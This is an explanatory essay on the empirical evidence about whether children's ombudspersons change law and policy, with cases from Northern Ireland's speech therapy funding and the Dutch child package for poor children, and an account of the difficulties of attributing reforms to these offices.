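# Whether children's ombudspersons change law and policy: the empirical evidence

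## What children's ombudspersons do and what counts as influence

A children's ombudsperson is an independent public office that promotes and monitors children's rights. The state creates and pays for the office, but the office usually sets its own priorities and reports directly to the public. Its official title is children's commissioner in England, child and youth advocate in several Canadian provinces, and *défenseur des enfants* in France. Some offices stand alone, while others are a department or a deputy's post inside a general human rights body. Most offices base their work on the Convention on the Rights of the Child, the 1989 United Nations treaty that sets out the civil, political, economic, social and cultural rights of people under 18.

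Many offices help individual children, such as a girl whose local school has refused her a place. They also try to change a law, policy or service for many children at once, which is known as systemic advocacy. The results of systemic advocacy are harder to see than those of individual cases. The office will know within months whether the school has admitted the girl, but a new law on school admissions may take years, and parties, charities, courts and civil servants will all have influenced it by the time it passes.

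The usual case for a separate office comes from *General Comment No. 2* (2002), guidance from the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, the independent experts who monitor how states carry out the treaty. The Committee acknowledged that adults' rights need protection too, but argued that children's stage of development makes them particularly vulnerable and that adults still rarely take their opinions into account. Most children cannot vote, and they have great difficulty using the courts and little access to organisations that might act for them. CRIN, the Child Rights International Network, gives a similar list, which includes children's lack of access to the lobbies that influence what government agencies do. These disadvantages may also make an ombudsperson's job hard, since a government that ignores the ombudsperson loses no votes among the children concerned.

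Norway appointed the first children's ombudsperson in 1981. Costa Rica followed in 1986 and the Italian region of Veneto in 1988, according to *Championing Children's Rights* (2012), UNICEF's summary of its global study. Growth sped up after 1989, first in Europe and Latin America. African and Asian countries followed from around the mid-2000s, mostly by adding a children's section to an existing human rights commission. UNICEF counted more than 200 institutions in over 70 countries, a figure given in both the summary and the full study, also titled *Championing Children's Rights* (Sedletzki 2013).

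A newer count, CRIN's *The role of ombudspersons, mediators and other national human rights institutions* (2017), drew on research in 197 jurisdictions and found 83 states with an institution, department or post specifically for children. CRIN counted states, whereas UNICEF's figure of 200 counted offices. A federal country can have many offices, and CRIN lists ten regional ones for Canada and nine for Austria. The category also has unclear boundaries. For example, CRIN lists Ghana's human rights commission but notes that it has no children's department. The difference between "over 70" and 83 is not good evidence of growth.

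The trend is clearer in Europe because the offices there have a membership body, the European Network of Ombudspersons for Children (ENOC). It began in 1997 with 10 institutions, according to *European Network of Ombudspersons for Children (ENOC)*, a page from Northern Ireland's commissioner (NICCY). By 2024 it had 44 in 34 countries, by ENOC's own count. This growth in numbers is weak evidence that the offices have an effect, though, because the UN Committee has pressed many states to set one up, and some governments may have done so mainly to satisfy it.

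### Powers, and the usual limit on them

The best recent evidence on what these offices are legally allowed to do comes from Europe. In *Independent Children's Rights institutions*, Kilkelly, Klep and Paul (2023) surveyed all 44 ENOC members and received 35 replies. They accepted the answers without checking them, which matters less for a question about legal powers than for one about the offices' success.

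| Power | Offices that reported it, of 35 |
|---|---|
| Commission research | 34 |
| Advise the government | 33 |
| Investigate matters within their remit | 32 |
| Make submissions to parliament | 31 |
| Receive complaints, under their founding law | 27 |
| Intervene as a third party in a court case | 13 |
| Start legal action on behalf of children | 7 |
| Apply sanctions for violations of children's rights | 1 |

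The more coercive a power is, the fewer children's ombudspersons have it. Research, advice and submissions can inform or persuade, but they cannot compel. An investigation goes further because the office examines how a school, hospital or ministry has behaved, though it may depend on that body's cooperation. An office that intervenes in a court case tells the judge what it thinks children's rights require, but it is not a party to the dispute, and the judge makes the decision.

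The UN Committee's guidance goes further, calling for powers to compel witnesses, obtain documents, enter places of detention and bring cases in the office's own name. That guidance does not bind states either, and practice falls well short of it. One office told Kilkelly and colleagues that it could enter residential homes only with consent, that it could not enforce its findings, and that some service providers had at times ignored its letters.

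So nobody usually has to do what a children's ombudsperson says. In June 2026, for example, the children's commissioner for England demanded that the government open a child protection authority immediately (Eichler, 2026, *Government urged to create child protection authority 'today'*), but she could not open it herself. Even a legal right to be heard changes this only a little. Of the 35 European offices, 12 said that their government must consult them when it reforms the law, but a government that has to consult an office does not have to agree with it.

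Sedletzki calls the ombudsperson's remaining powers "soft power", meaning the ability to report, bring people together, mediate and persuade. On this view, ombudspersons are weak partly by design. Parliaments make the law, courts give remedies and ministries run services, while the ombudsperson tries to get each of them to do it better for children. This division of labour is coherent, but it means that another institution takes the final action behind almost every result an office might want to claim.

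### Six steps from a report to a child's life

We can divide an ombudsperson's influence into six steps: the office's activity, the attention it receives, acceptance of its recommendations, changes in law or policy, changes in practice, and changes in children's lives. A hypothetical recommendation shows how much can go wrong between the first step and the last.

Suppose a children's ombudsperson keeps hearing from foster children who live apart from their siblings and rarely see them. Her staff visit a dozen fostering services, interview sixty children and publish a report. Its only recommendation is that the law should require every local council to arrange a meeting at least once a month for siblings in care who live apart. This is the office's activity, and it can already go badly. If the councils refused to hand over their records and the office had no power to demand them, the report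 would rest on little more than the sixty interviews.

Next, somebody with influence has to notice the report. Newspapers cover it, and a parliamentary committee invites the ombudsperson to give evidence. Political scientists call it agenda-setting when decision-makers take up an issue, whatever they then decide about it. If the report had come out in the week of a budget crisis, they might not have taken it up. UNICEF acknowledges in its summary that policymakers may not even consider an office's recommendations.

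When a minister accepts an ombudsperson's recommendation, this commits the government to little. The government may accept it only "in principle" or refer it to a working group, and a reshuffle six months later can bring in a minister who has never heard of the recommendation.

In this case the government brings in a bill and parliament passes it, but the words "where practicable" were added during drafting. The law now applies to all 40 councils, which have to find drivers, rooms and staff hours. Practice changes only in the councils that do. Others have no money for it, decide that monthly meetings are not practicable, or record a ten-minute video call as a meeting.

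A change in practice also does not show whether children benefit. Monthly meetings may help two sisters keep a bond that would otherwise have faded, but a boy whose older brother used to hit him may dread each visit. The councils' figures would count these meetings in the same way, so the only way to find out how they affect the children is to ask them.

The steps need not come in this order. A fostering service might read the report and start arranging visits long before any bill. Something similar happened in early 2012, when UNICEF says British border authorities promised to stop rapidly returning unaccompanied children to France after England's commissioner had exposed the practice. An effort that fails at one step can still have side effects, such as a coalition of charities that tries again after the next election. UNICEF argues that evaluators should count these effects, which is reasonable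 as long as they don't treat a new coalition as equivalent to a new law.

A current Irish case has reached the third step. The Ombudsman for Children's Office's *Milestones Missed* (November 2026) found that the state had failed to deliver developmental health checks effectively to all children under six. The Irish Times' *Thousands of children without under-six health checks face increased risk, watchdog finds* (2026) noted four recommendations to the Health Service Executive, which runs public health services. The executive quickly accepted the findings and promised a national oversight group to carry out the recommendations. It is too early to know whether more young children will receive the checks as a result.

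The number of reports that an office publishes measures only the first step, not whether anything changed. An office that publishes thirty reports which no minister answers has a count thirty times as high as an office whose single report leads to monthly meetings between separated siblings. The count can also rise because the government ignored a report and the office had to publish on the same problem again. Counting reports is practical because the office controls the number and knows it on the last day of the year, when the annual report is due. Kilkelly and colleagues found that annual reports are the most common way for European offices to account for their results, and that 15 of the 28 offices that answered a question about who evaluates their performance goals said that they alone did.

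The implementation rate, the share of an office's recommendations judged to have been carried out, is a better measure because it reflects what other people did. But the rate depends heavily on who does the judging, and an office could raise it by recommending things the ministry already meant to do.

### Telling an office's effect from other causes

That last possibility raises the question of cause, which would remain even if every step went well. If the siblings do now meet, we still need to know whether the ombudsperson was the reason. Four terms recur in attempts to answer questions like this.

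The counterfactual is what would have happened had the office not existed or not acted. Nobody can observe it, so researchers estimate it, for example from a similar country that has no such office. If a foster carers' association had lobbied for the same law for six years and the minister had already promised it, much the same law might have passed without the office.

A baseline is a measurement taken before an office starts, or before it makes a particular recommendation, against which researchers can compare later change. If 30% of separated siblings met monthly before a report and 55% did three years later, the rise is 25 percentage points, which researchers couldn't measure without the first figure. Ireland's Ombudsman for Children's Office lacked a baseline for missed health checks because nobody had complete data on how many children had missed them, so any later improvement will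 be hard to demonstrate.

Even with a baseline, we still need to estimate how much the figure would have changed without an ombudsperson. A neighbouring country with no ombudsperson might have seen its figure rise by 18 points, from 32 to 50, over the same three years. If the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is a large assumption, the ombudsperson could account for only 7 of the 25 points.

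Attribution is the claim that a change would not have happened without the office, so it depends on a believable estimate of what would have happened otherwise. To attribute the sibling law to the ombudsperson, a researcher would have to show that the carers' campaign alone would not have led parliament to pass it.

Contribution is the weaker claim that the office was one of several causes of a change. Officials' memories of having the office's report on their desks can support this claim, as can a draft bill that borrows the report's wording. But showing that the office contributed does not establish how much it mattered relative to the other causes, or whether the change would have happened without it.

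One office told Kilkelly and colleagues that it cannot always attribute a reform directly to its own work, because other groups often recommend the same changes. Another reported that courts follow its observations in 80 percent of the cases in which it comments on the detention of young migrants. That figure measures agreement. Estimating the office's influence would also require knowing how often judges decide the same way in similar cases where it does not comment. A rate of 75 percent in those cases would mean that the observations add very little, while a rate of 30 percent would mean that they add a great deal.

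Timing also makes influence harder to assess. Sedletzki points out that the effects of a policy change usually appear after the period an evaluation covers, and recommends that offices set interim goals. After three years, an evaluator can reasonably hope to find that a minister has accepted a recommendation, or perhaps that a law has passed, but the children the law was meant to help may not yet have had their first visit.

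## Reviews across many countries

A study of a single office offers no comparison. Reviews of many offices could, for instance, compare countries that created an office early with countries that created one late or never did. But the best-known international reviews mostly collect what the offices and their supporters report, so they are a good guide to what ombudspersons attempt but less reliable about what they achieve.

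### UNICEF's global reviews

UNICEF's Innocenti research centre in Florence published much of the early work, including some by Gerison Lansdown, a children's rights specialist. Imanian (2016) reviewed this literature in a doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Impact of Independent Children's Rights Institutions*, and reports Lansdown's 1997 view that the mere existence of an ombudsperson shows a society that children matter as individuals. On this view, an office succeeds to some degree just by opening, whatever it does afterwards. A testable version would be that adults think differently about children some years after an office opens, and testing it would require a survey from before the opening. Lansdown also thought the offices had influenced law and policy well for their size, but warned that social change is complex and that one institution has only a weak influence on it.

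Doek (2011), in *Independent Human Rights Institutions for Children*, looked at the offices from the standpoint of the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which Doek chaired from 2001 to 2007. According to Imanian, Doek took governments' reports to the Committee as evidence that the offices contribute a good deal to carrying out the Convention. These reports have the advantage that the offices do not write them, but governments have a reason to speak well of their offices if the Committee urged them to set them up. Doek accepted that the effect of recommendations, awareness campaigns and advocacy is hard to measure.

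Sedletzki's 2013 global study is much larger. It draws on a survey that 67 institutions answered, about a third of the 200 or more that UNICEF counted, and on legislation, academic work, the offices' own reports and discussions with the offices. Trond Waage, a former Norwegian ombudsman for children, started the study, and the governments of Norway and Sweden, which both have such an office, were its main funders. Some of the people who knew most about the offices also had a stake in them, though that doesn't make the study's findings wrong.

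The study's introduction describes the offices as influential, with achievements ranging from significant changes in national policy to help for individual children. But in the foreword, the director of the research centre concedes that results are difficult to attribute directly to an office. Examples of success can show that an ombudsperson sometimes helps to change a policy, but a researcher would also have to count failed attempts to learn how often this happens.

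Few of the offices could have supplied such a count, because very few of the 67 had an effective system for monitoring and evaluating their own work, Imanian notes. They relied on surveys of public awareness, comments from partner organisations, press coverage and complaint numbers. UNICEF suggested other indicators for outside evaluators: whether policymakers take the office seriously, whether its mandate is sufficient, how strong its working relationships are, how independent it is, and how visible and accessible it is to children. These mostly describe the office itself, so an office could do well on all of them even if no law changed and children's lives stayed much the same.

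### What 28 European offices reported

For *Understanding the Impact of Independent Human Rights Institutions for Children*, Imanian and Thomas (2019) asked European offices more directly about impact. They emailed a short questionnaire to all 42 ENOC members in May 2012 and, after several reminders, received 28 replies. Denmark, France, Poland and Russia declined, and the rest did not answer. An ombudsperson or commissioner completed the form in six offices, and a deputy, head of unit, adviser or more junior officer completed it in the others.

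The two open questions were where the office expected its work to have a significant impact and where it had seen one. The researchers sorted the answers into four areas, and an office could appear in more than one.

| Area of impact | Offices that expected it, of 28 | Offices that reported it, of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of children and services for them | 17 | 10 |
| Awareness of children's rights | 14 | 13 |
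| Law and policy | 12 | 17 |
| Children's participation in decisions | 10 | 3 |

More offices named law and policy as an actual impact than as an expected one, while far fewer named children's participation as an actual impact than as an expected one. The offices answered both questions in the same questionnaire, so these differences don't show whether their impact exceeded or fell short of an earlier forecast. The totals also don't show how many offices gave different answers to the two questions. Ten offices named law and policy both times. Seven more, including England, Sweden and Serbia, named it only as an actual impact, while Finland and Italy named it only as an expected one.

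Imanian and Thomas offer several explanations for the mismatch. Some respondents may have misunderstood the questions or thought about them inconsistently, some plans may have turned out differently in practice, and impact may be easier to achieve in some areas than in others. Impact may also be easier to name in some areas. An office that had secured a new law on playground safety and had also got teachers to listen to their pupils would probably think of the law first, because only the law has a title and a date.

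How the researchers sorted the answers also matters, because some answers were much more detailed than others. Portugal listed specific changes, including special education allowances and safety requirements for playgrounds. Wales replied that its impacts were "too numerous to mention", so the researchers recorded no impact for it in any area. Northern Ireland's commissioner wrote of making children visible and having their voices heard, especially on services such as speech therapy. The researchers put this under awareness but could as easily have put it under participation. Iceland's answer, as Imanian quotes it, was that children's rights had developed greatly since the office opened in 1995, which could be true even if the office had done nothing.

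The figure of 17 is the number of offices that, when asked about their impact, wrote something the researchers classed as a change in law or policy. The researchers did not check whether the laws had changed or whether the offices had played a part. Imanian concludes that, with hindsight, "the survey was not a great bit of research".

The survey's findings about evaluation are more reliable, since an office is likely to know whether anyone has evaluated it. Imanian and Thomas report that fourteen offices, half of those that replied, had never been evaluated. The thesis lists fifteen, which fits better with the thirteen that did report an evaluation. Eight of the unevaluated offices had opened within the previous six years and may have had few results yet. The older ones mainly blamed a lack of money and staff. Of the thirteen evaluated offices, six had evaluated themselves and only seven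 had been evaluated by outsiders.

The offices that had tried to measure their impact used measures ranging from the number of laws changed to their relations with partner organisations. Those that handle individual cases relied heavily on casework, where results are concrete and easy to count. But the number of complaints is a poor guide to an office's success. Complaints may rise because more children have heard of the office or because schools and care homes are treating children worse.

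### Finland and Northern Ireland

The survey was also a way to recruit offices for closer study. Twelve said they were willing, and two showed particular interest at ENOC's 2012 conference. Imanian and Thomas call these two only "the Ombudsman" and "the Commissioner", but Imanian identifies them as the offices of Finland and Northern Ireland. Both dated from the mid-2000s and were led by former politicians. Finland's office was very small and took no individual complaints. Northern Ireland's had more money and legal powers and dealt with about 650 enquiries a year.

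The fieldwork took place in 2013. In Finland the researchers interviewed the ombudsman, six staff, eleven adults from outside the office and four young people. In Northern Ireland they interviewed the commissioner, seven senior staff, eleven outside adults and two young people. The outside adults included civil servants, academics and people from charities.

The interviews borrowed from appreciative inquiry, a method in which researchers ask an organisation about its best work to help it build on that work. Imanian chose it partly because the offices feared being judged ineffective. Even so, their staff had trouble naming specific impacts. In Finland they said it was too early, they could not separate their effect from that of other organisations, and the office did not consistently record or follow up its work. In Northern Ireland the head of policy said change came slowly and the office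 did not have its hands "on the policy levers".

The projects that the researchers selected as good practice were at very different stages. In Finland, young adults who had grown up in care toured six places and met about 120 children who were still there. One of them later joined a ministry working group on child welfare. Another of the young adults said that without the ombudsman they would still have been holding meetings in their own small charity. This claim is believable because it concerns access to politicians, which the group had previously lacked. The tour's effect on policy is harder to determine. In 2012 the violent death of an eight-year-old girl known to the child welfare services caused a public outcry. The researchers credit the ombudsman's office with a timely response that amplified the tour's impact, but the outcry might have pushed ministers to act even without the tour.

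A second Finnish project concerned local government. The office surveyed about 140 children, of whom 42 percent said they had no influence on their municipality's decisions. The ombudsman then raised the matter in a ministry working group, which proposed requiring every municipality to run a youth council. About 80 percent of municipalities already had one, so the proposal would directly affect only the remaining fifth. It was not yet law when the fieldwork ended.

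In Northern Ireland the commissioner campaigned against a plan to leave under-18s out of a new law on age discrimination by shops, gyms and other services. Imanian and Thomas describe the campaign's impact in the future tense. Another project produced a result. A pupil suspended from school without a proper hearing went to court, and the commissioner intervened to help with the legal arguments. The suspension eventually turned out to be illegal. The office then pressed for new guidance to schools, but its head of legal work told Imanian that nobody would let the office know whether this had worked.

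### From speech therapy complaints to new money

The strongest case in the study began with 128 complaints to the Northern Ireland office from parents and young people who could not get speech and language therapy. Many of the complaints concerned special schools. In 2005 the office began a review under its legal power to examine whether public services for children are adequate and effective. The review found that standards and waiting times varied widely from place to place. The commissioner later said that most therapists were spending their time on administrative tasks such as answering the phone and rearranging appointments.

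The office made six recommendations. When it checked on them the following year, more than a quarter of children were still waiting for services. The office then told the health department that it intended to carry out a formal investigation. The department asked to talk, and the two sides agreed that the department would put £1.2 million into the budget to help with administration and set up a taskforce, while the office would hold off on the investigation.

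The taskforce reported in 2008, but its recommendations stayed with the department for some time, which disappointed the commissioner. An action plan followed in 2011, with commitments to a common approach to commissioning therapy across the region, agreements between the health and education departments, and waits of no more than nine weeks.

This is better evidence than anything in the survey. The steps are on record, the money came soon after the threat of an investigation, and according to Imanian the action plan included an acknowledgement that the commissioner's reviews had led to additional funding. The episode also allows a rough comparison. The office had already made recommendations to the same department about the same problem, and many children were still waiting a year later, so the threat seems to have achieved what recommendations alone had not. Complaints had also kept rising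 in the meantime, which weakens the comparison, but it is still hard to believe that the department would have provided the same money at the same time without the office.

There is less evidence about whether the money helped children than about the money itself. Imanian and Thomas list "significant improvement to services" among the project's merits, but they report no waiting times from after the money arrived. The £1.2 million may have allowed therapists to see many more children, or growing demand may have absorbed it. Finding out would require the waiting lists for 2006 and 2011, and ideally those of a comparable region for the same years.

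The case also depended on the threat of a formal investigation, though the office had yet to carry one out when Imanian studied it. Most European offices can investigate in some form, as Kilkelly and colleagues later found, but a ministry will make concessions to avoid an investigation only if it expects the investigation to harm it. Finland's ombudsman, who took no complaints and had struggled to keep staff, would have had difficulty making the same threat.

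### Partners who saw little impact

Most of the outside adults thought the two offices had helped to change attitudes and identify gaps in children's rights. Some were much less impressed. One in Finland described the ombudsman's impact as "very mediated", because the office could only ask questions and report on children's situation. One in Northern Ireland cited the age of criminal responsibility as a law the commissioner had failed to change, and said the office had held "some high profile events rather than significant impact on law and policy".

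In Northern Ireland, according to Imanian, these critics came from government departments and from influential charities that had campaigned to create the office. After ten years they could not point to any particular impact. In an independent review by Deena Haydon in 2006, organisations that dealt with the office had also found it difficult to say what it had achieved in its first three years.

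The offices may have had effects that outsiders did not see. Imanian and Thomas say that outsiders sometimes knew too little about the offices' work, and the speech therapy money shows that some of an office's partners could overlook or discount its effect. Imanian also finds some of the criticism harsh. The first commissioner fell ill and died, an interim commissioner then ran the office for nearly a year, and the return of devolved government in 2007 and the recession of 2008 followed soon after. Still, the charities had hoped for changes in the law across Northern Ireland, and the staff's own answers gave little sign that these had happened.

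### A template in place of standard indicators

Imanian and Thomas conclude that standard measures of effectiveness are unlikely to be very useful. The offices differ in their powers, budgets and political settings, and it is very difficult to attribute an effect objectively to any of them. Counting amended laws, for example, would favour Northern Ireland's commissioner, who found it easier to influence legislation, over Finland's ombudsman, who thought the country's laws were mostly sound and worked on how municipalities applied them.

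They propose instead that each office evaluate its projects one at a time, using a common template. Before a project starts, staff write down why they chose it, whether they consulted their young advisers, and which law, policy or practice they want to change. They then record the resources they used, what they produced, how decision-makers reacted, how they publicised the work and what changed, with evidence for each change. Staff do the same for later phases of the project. Over several years, an office could learn from these small evaluations what works in its own setting.

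The template would fill a gap, because the two offices seldom recorded or followed up their work. Writing down an aim at the start of a project also makes it harder to redefine success afterwards. But none of the questions Imanian lists for staff covers who else was pressing for the change or whether it would have happened anyway. Imanian and Thomas advise offices to concentrate on how they have used their unique powers instead of trying to isolate their impact. The completed forms could therefore document an office's contribution to a change, but they would rarely show that the office caused it.

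The case against standard indicators is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers did not test any. The scholarship that funded the thesis had called for indicators, and Imanian still meant to design them when the case studies began. But there was not enough time or cooperation from the offices, and Imanian also worried that the indicators would become a box-ticking exercise. The template also contains at least one standard measure of its own, a question about whether the authorities accepted, rejected, adapted or ignored the office's recommendations. Adding up the answers would give something close to an implementation rate, and some Canadian provinces already count recommendations in this way. Differences between countries are a good reason not to rank Finland against Northern Ireland on such a rate, but each office could still compare its own rate from one year to the next.

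The template has had only a small trial. Northern Ireland's office filled it in for the projects that Imanian requested and found it useful for reflection but difficult to complete. Finland's office could offer only general comments because its ombudsman had just left.

A more serious problem is how the offices and interviewees were chosen. Both offices had volunteered, and both suggested people to interview. Northern Ireland's office also controlled access to its young advisers and at first said none were interested. Imanian tried to correct for this by asking critical interviewees to recommend others, which is probably why critics feature as prominently as they do. But Imanian did not interview the critics a second time or put their criticisms to the offices, and regrets this in the thesis.

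The researchers selected the projects in a similar way. They asked people which ones had worked, then chose among these using criteria such as children's participation, good timing, networking and a positive ethos. Imanian later presents much the same list as the features of best practice. The study cannot support that conclusion, because projects without these features were unlikely to be selected and the researchers did not examine comparable projects that failed. Some projects without the features may have changed laws, and some with them may have changed nothing. The selection criteria may also explain why Imanian and Thomas count the promotion of children's participation among the offices' most noticeable impacts, although only three of the 28 offices in their survey had reported it.

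An older study used a better sample because it included the ombudsman's failures. In 1991 Melton, an American child psychologist, published an evaluation of Norway's office, which was then about ten years old. According to Imanian, Melton sorted the ombudsman's official statements by whether their outcome was positive, negative, mixed or unknown, and picked cases from every group. Melton then interviewed people involved in each decision, mostly senior officials and researchers, about the part the ombudsman had played. The verdict was generally positive for a young office with few resources, though it relied on people's memories and impressions.

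Neither approach makes up for a missing baseline. Imanian found that no earlier evaluation of children's ombudspersons had been able to compare the state of children's rights before and after an office opened. For Norway, where the office opened in 1981, that comparison would require figures collected before then.

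## The Dutch evaluation of the first five years

The Netherlands could have avoided this problem, because an evaluation was already planned when its office opened, but nobody set up a baseline. While the law was going through parliament, the Council of State, which advises on legislation, questioned what a children's ombudsman would add to existing organisations. Partly because of these doubts, the Senate was promised that researchers would evaluate the law after five years. The office opened on 1 April 2011 inside the National Ombudsman, the institution that handles complaints about Dutch public bodies.

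Bruning, Rap and colleagues at Leiden University published their evaluation, *Evaluatie Wet Kinderombudsman*, in June 2017. It covers April 2011 to March 2016. The team of lawyers, public administration scholars and education researchers asked whether the office had done what the law required, whether it was independent enough, and what impact it had had on policy and society. The university was not a complete outsider, since it also prepared the office's yearly monitor of children's rights, though the evaluators reported sharp criticism of that monitor.

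Most of the evidence on policy comes from 38 interviews with 48 people. They included people from ministries, charities, youth care organisations, other complaints bodies and the office itself. Early interviewees suggested later ones. Imanian and Thomas could not reach as wide a range of people in Finland or Northern Ireland, and the Dutch interviewees included staff of ministries that the office had criticised. Both the first children's ombudsman and his successor took part. The first had left in 2016 after a new National Ombudsman declined to nominate him for a second term, and this public dispute may have influenced some answers.

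The researchers also analysed the office's publications, surveyed 975 pupils and interviewed 30 young people. They had planned to ask children and parents who had contacted the office whether they were satisfied, but too few agreed to take part. The evaluation therefore provides very little evidence on whether the office helped the people who came to it.

### What the office produced

In its first five years the office published 40 research reports and 29 reports on individual complaints, and sent 24 letters of advice to the government and parliament. It also registered about 9,600 contacts from the public. *De Kinderombudsman op de kaart* (Klep, Pattyn and colleagues, 2018), a journal summary by members of the same team, gives 1,063 contacts for 2012 and 2,752 for 2015. The office classed only 215 of the roughly 9,600 contacts as complaints. Minors made 14 of these complaints, none of them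 after 2013.

Bruning and colleagues conclude that the office carried out its legal tasks and so, in general, achieved the aims of the law. This finding mostly concerns the office's activity rather than its impact. The law did not state its aims explicitly, so the evaluators derived four from its text and the explanatory memorandum: to monitor children's rights, to handle complaints about them, to cover the whole field of youth policy, and to give children's views a prominent place in the office's work. An office could achieve the first three even if every ministry ignored its reports. The evaluators had doubts about the fourth, because children had contributed to many investigations but had no part in setting the office's priorities.

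The evaluators compared the Dutch office's tasks, budget, independence and output with those of the offices in Flanders, England, Norway and Greece. The Dutch office had slightly less money than the first three and was no less productive. Norway's office, for example, produced about one large study a year, and England's published five large reports in 2015–16. This comparison has a similar limit, because it did not cover what happened to laws or to children in the five places.

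The pupil survey measured awareness of the children's ombudsman outside the office itself. Of the 475 primary school pupils, mostly aged 10 to 12, 48 percent had heard of the ombudsman, as had 72 percent of the 500 secondary school pupils. When the researchers asked these pupils what the ombudsman was for, most mentioned children's rights, so few seem to have falsely claimed to have heard of it.

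The samples were weaker than their size suggests. Only 14 of the 176 primary schools approached took part, along with 10 of 121 secondary schools and none of 55 vocational colleges. In the secondary schools, parents had to consent online and pupils then had to open an emailed link, which families who already knew of the office were probably more likely to do. The evaluators therefore treat about 50 percent as the safest estimate for both groups. Pupils who did not describe themselves as Dutch and those in the less academic secondary streams were less likely to have heard of the office, though they may well need it more.

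### Four reasons why impact was hard to measure

The evaluators were much more cautious about the office's effect on policy. They gave four reasons why it was so hard to establish.

The law told the office to promote respect for children's rights but set no concrete results for it to achieve. People also disagree about which results are good. A refugee charity would welcome a residence permit for an asylum seeker's child who had grown up in the country, while a minister who had promised stricter rules might see it as a failure.

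Like most of its counterparts, the office also had authority but could not force anyone to act, and other organisations were usually working on the same subjects. The evaluators thought it almost impossible to work out afterwards how much each organisation had contributed.

An evaluator can also easily overlook effects that come late or indirectly, for example when an official absorbs an idea without remembering where it came from. Finally, the evaluation had no baseline against which to measure change.

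The lack of goals in the law is a less serious obstacle than it seems, because each of the office's recommendations is itself a goal. If the office recommends that a ministry change a rule, an evaluator can check whether the rule has changed. People may still disagree about whether the new rule is good for children.

Researchers could also have reconstructed part of the missing baseline. From 2012 the office published its monitor of children's rights every year, and in the foreword to the first edition the ombudsman called it a baseline. The monitor brought together figures that other bodies already collected, so researchers should have been able to trace some of them back to before April 2011. That would have shown whether children's circumstances had changed, though not why. Bruning and colleagues discuss whether the monitor was worth the work it caused, which several ministry officials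 doubted, but they do not use its figures to look for change.

The presence of other actors is the hardest obstacle to remove. Three members of the team, Klep, Rap and Pattyn, returned to it in *How to Research Independent Children's Rights Institutions* (2022). They argue that researchers should study the politics behind an office's creation, its independence in law and in practice, and the other organisations working in its field. Studying those organisations would help an evaluator identify rival explanations for a new law, but the evaluator would still have to test them.

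The Leiden team asked all its interviewees when they thought the office had been successful, and for an example, rather than measuring its success. The interviewers did not suggest any topics, so outsiders had to remember successes unprompted, which is an advantage over a list of achievements from the office. But a question about success will bring up few failures, and people tend to remember what was in the news.

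Many interviewees said the office's main achievement was drawing attention to children's rights. They said the ombudsman's frequent media appearances had helped put issues on the political agenda, such as child abuse, high-conflict divorces and children who were not in school. Staff of charities, a ministry, an inspectorate and other complaints bodies all gave similar answers. This is fairly good evidence of agenda-setting, because these people work where political agendas are set and had no shared reason to flatter the office.

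They also named particular reports and activities, including a plan against bullying in schools and the office's work for the "children's pardon", a scheme that let some asylum seekers' children stay in the country. Different kinds of organisation gave the same examples, but only the office's own staff named casework as a success. The evaluators suggest that outsiders had heard little about it because the office seldom publicised individual cases.

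### The child package

The most frequently named success was the office's work on child poverty. In June 2013 it published a report on children in poor families. For the report, it interviewed 25 children and young people and looked at what municipalities were doing for children in poverty. The office advised municipalities to give more help directly to children and proposed a "child package" of goods and services in kind, which could include, for example, membership of a sports club that the parents could not afford.

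Municipalities took up the idea quickly. Bruning and colleagues cite figures from Bureau Bartels, a research firm that studied the packages for the social affairs ministry in 2015 and 2016.

| Date | Municipalities with a child package |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 12% |
| October 2016 | 44% of the 353 studied, including those with a similar bundle |

The second figure is about 155 municipalities, and another 8 percent were setting up a package at the time. The firm wrote that child poverty had risen high on the political agenda mainly because of the ombudsman's report. It also linked the report directly to the responsible state secretary's promise of extra money for poor children.

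This is the best evidence in the evaluation. An outside firm counted what municipalities had done, so the result does not depend on anyone's opinion of the office. The office had also introduced the package's name, which makes the idea easier to trace than a general call to do more about poverty. And many municipalities had set up a scheme within three and a half years, rather than only promising one.

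The rise from 12 to 44 percent may be overstated, because the later figure includes bundles that merely resembled a child package, while the earlier one dates from before the firm's own studies and may rest on a narrower definition. Both figures also date from after the proposal, so neither is a baseline. Some municipalities may have offered poor children a similar bundle under another name before 2013. If 10 percent had already done so, for example, the office could be responsible for at most 34 of the 44 percentage points.

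The extra money also makes the report's effect harder to identify. A municipality might have set up a package because its officials had read the ombudsman's report, or because it had new funds for poor children and needed a way to spend them. If the report had helped secure the funding, the office could claim some credit either way. But a test of whether the office caused the packages to spread would have to separate these two routes from other pressures on municipalities.

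The count also does not show what the packages contained or who received them. One municipality might have paid for swimming lessons, school trips and winter coats for every poor child, while another might have listed its existing subsidies on a single web page. A member of the ombudsman's staff told the evaluators that, whether or not the packages were good, the office had at least got municipalities to consider children's situation when making poverty policy.

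The evaluation contains no figures on whether child poverty fell. Even if it did fall, the packages might not have been the reason, since jobs, wages, rents and benefits also affect how many families are poor. A fifteen-year-old girl told the researchers in an interview that you are still poor with such a package, because it does not suddenly give anyone a normal income.

She was right that the poverty rate would miss most of the effect. Poverty statistics usually measure household income, so a child whose municipality pays for football will normally still be counted as poor. A better test would measure how many poor children joined clubs, went on school trips and felt left out before and after their municipality introduced a package, and compare the change with that in municipalities without one. This comparison would have been possible because municipalities started on different dates,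 but Bruning and colleagues report no such results.

### Sympathetic topics and local proposals

Another report, on taking DNA from convicted minors, had come out less than three months earlier, in April 2013. It drew an official reaction, but according to a member of the ombudsman's staff, nobody acted on the office's position.

The staff member thought sympathy explained the difference. You would need "a heart of stone" not to take on child poverty, she told the evaluators, whereas DNA was about young people who had perhaps done something wrong. A colleague also thought the poverty report's emotional appeal had helped it. The evaluators agreed, concluding that the office has more impact on subjects such as poverty and bullying than on less sympathetic ones.

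This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. It consists largely of the views of the office's own staff, who have a reason to blame a failure on the subject rather than the report. The two reports also differed in other ways. The poverty report drew on interviews with 25 children and offered municipalities something new to set up, while the DNA report discussed three individual cases and concerned a criminal justice practice. The children's pardon, which several interviewees counted among the successes, dealt with immigration, where sympathy for children competes with strong political opposition.

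Even if sympathetic topics lead to more change, the office may not have more influence on them. Charities, journalists and members of parliament also work on child poverty, so a reform may be likely with or without an ombudsman. Hardly anyone lobbies for young offenders, so any small change the office won for them might owe more to its work than a popular scheme for poor children would. The evaluators similarly conclude that the office should also try to get less sympathetic subjects onto the political agenda.

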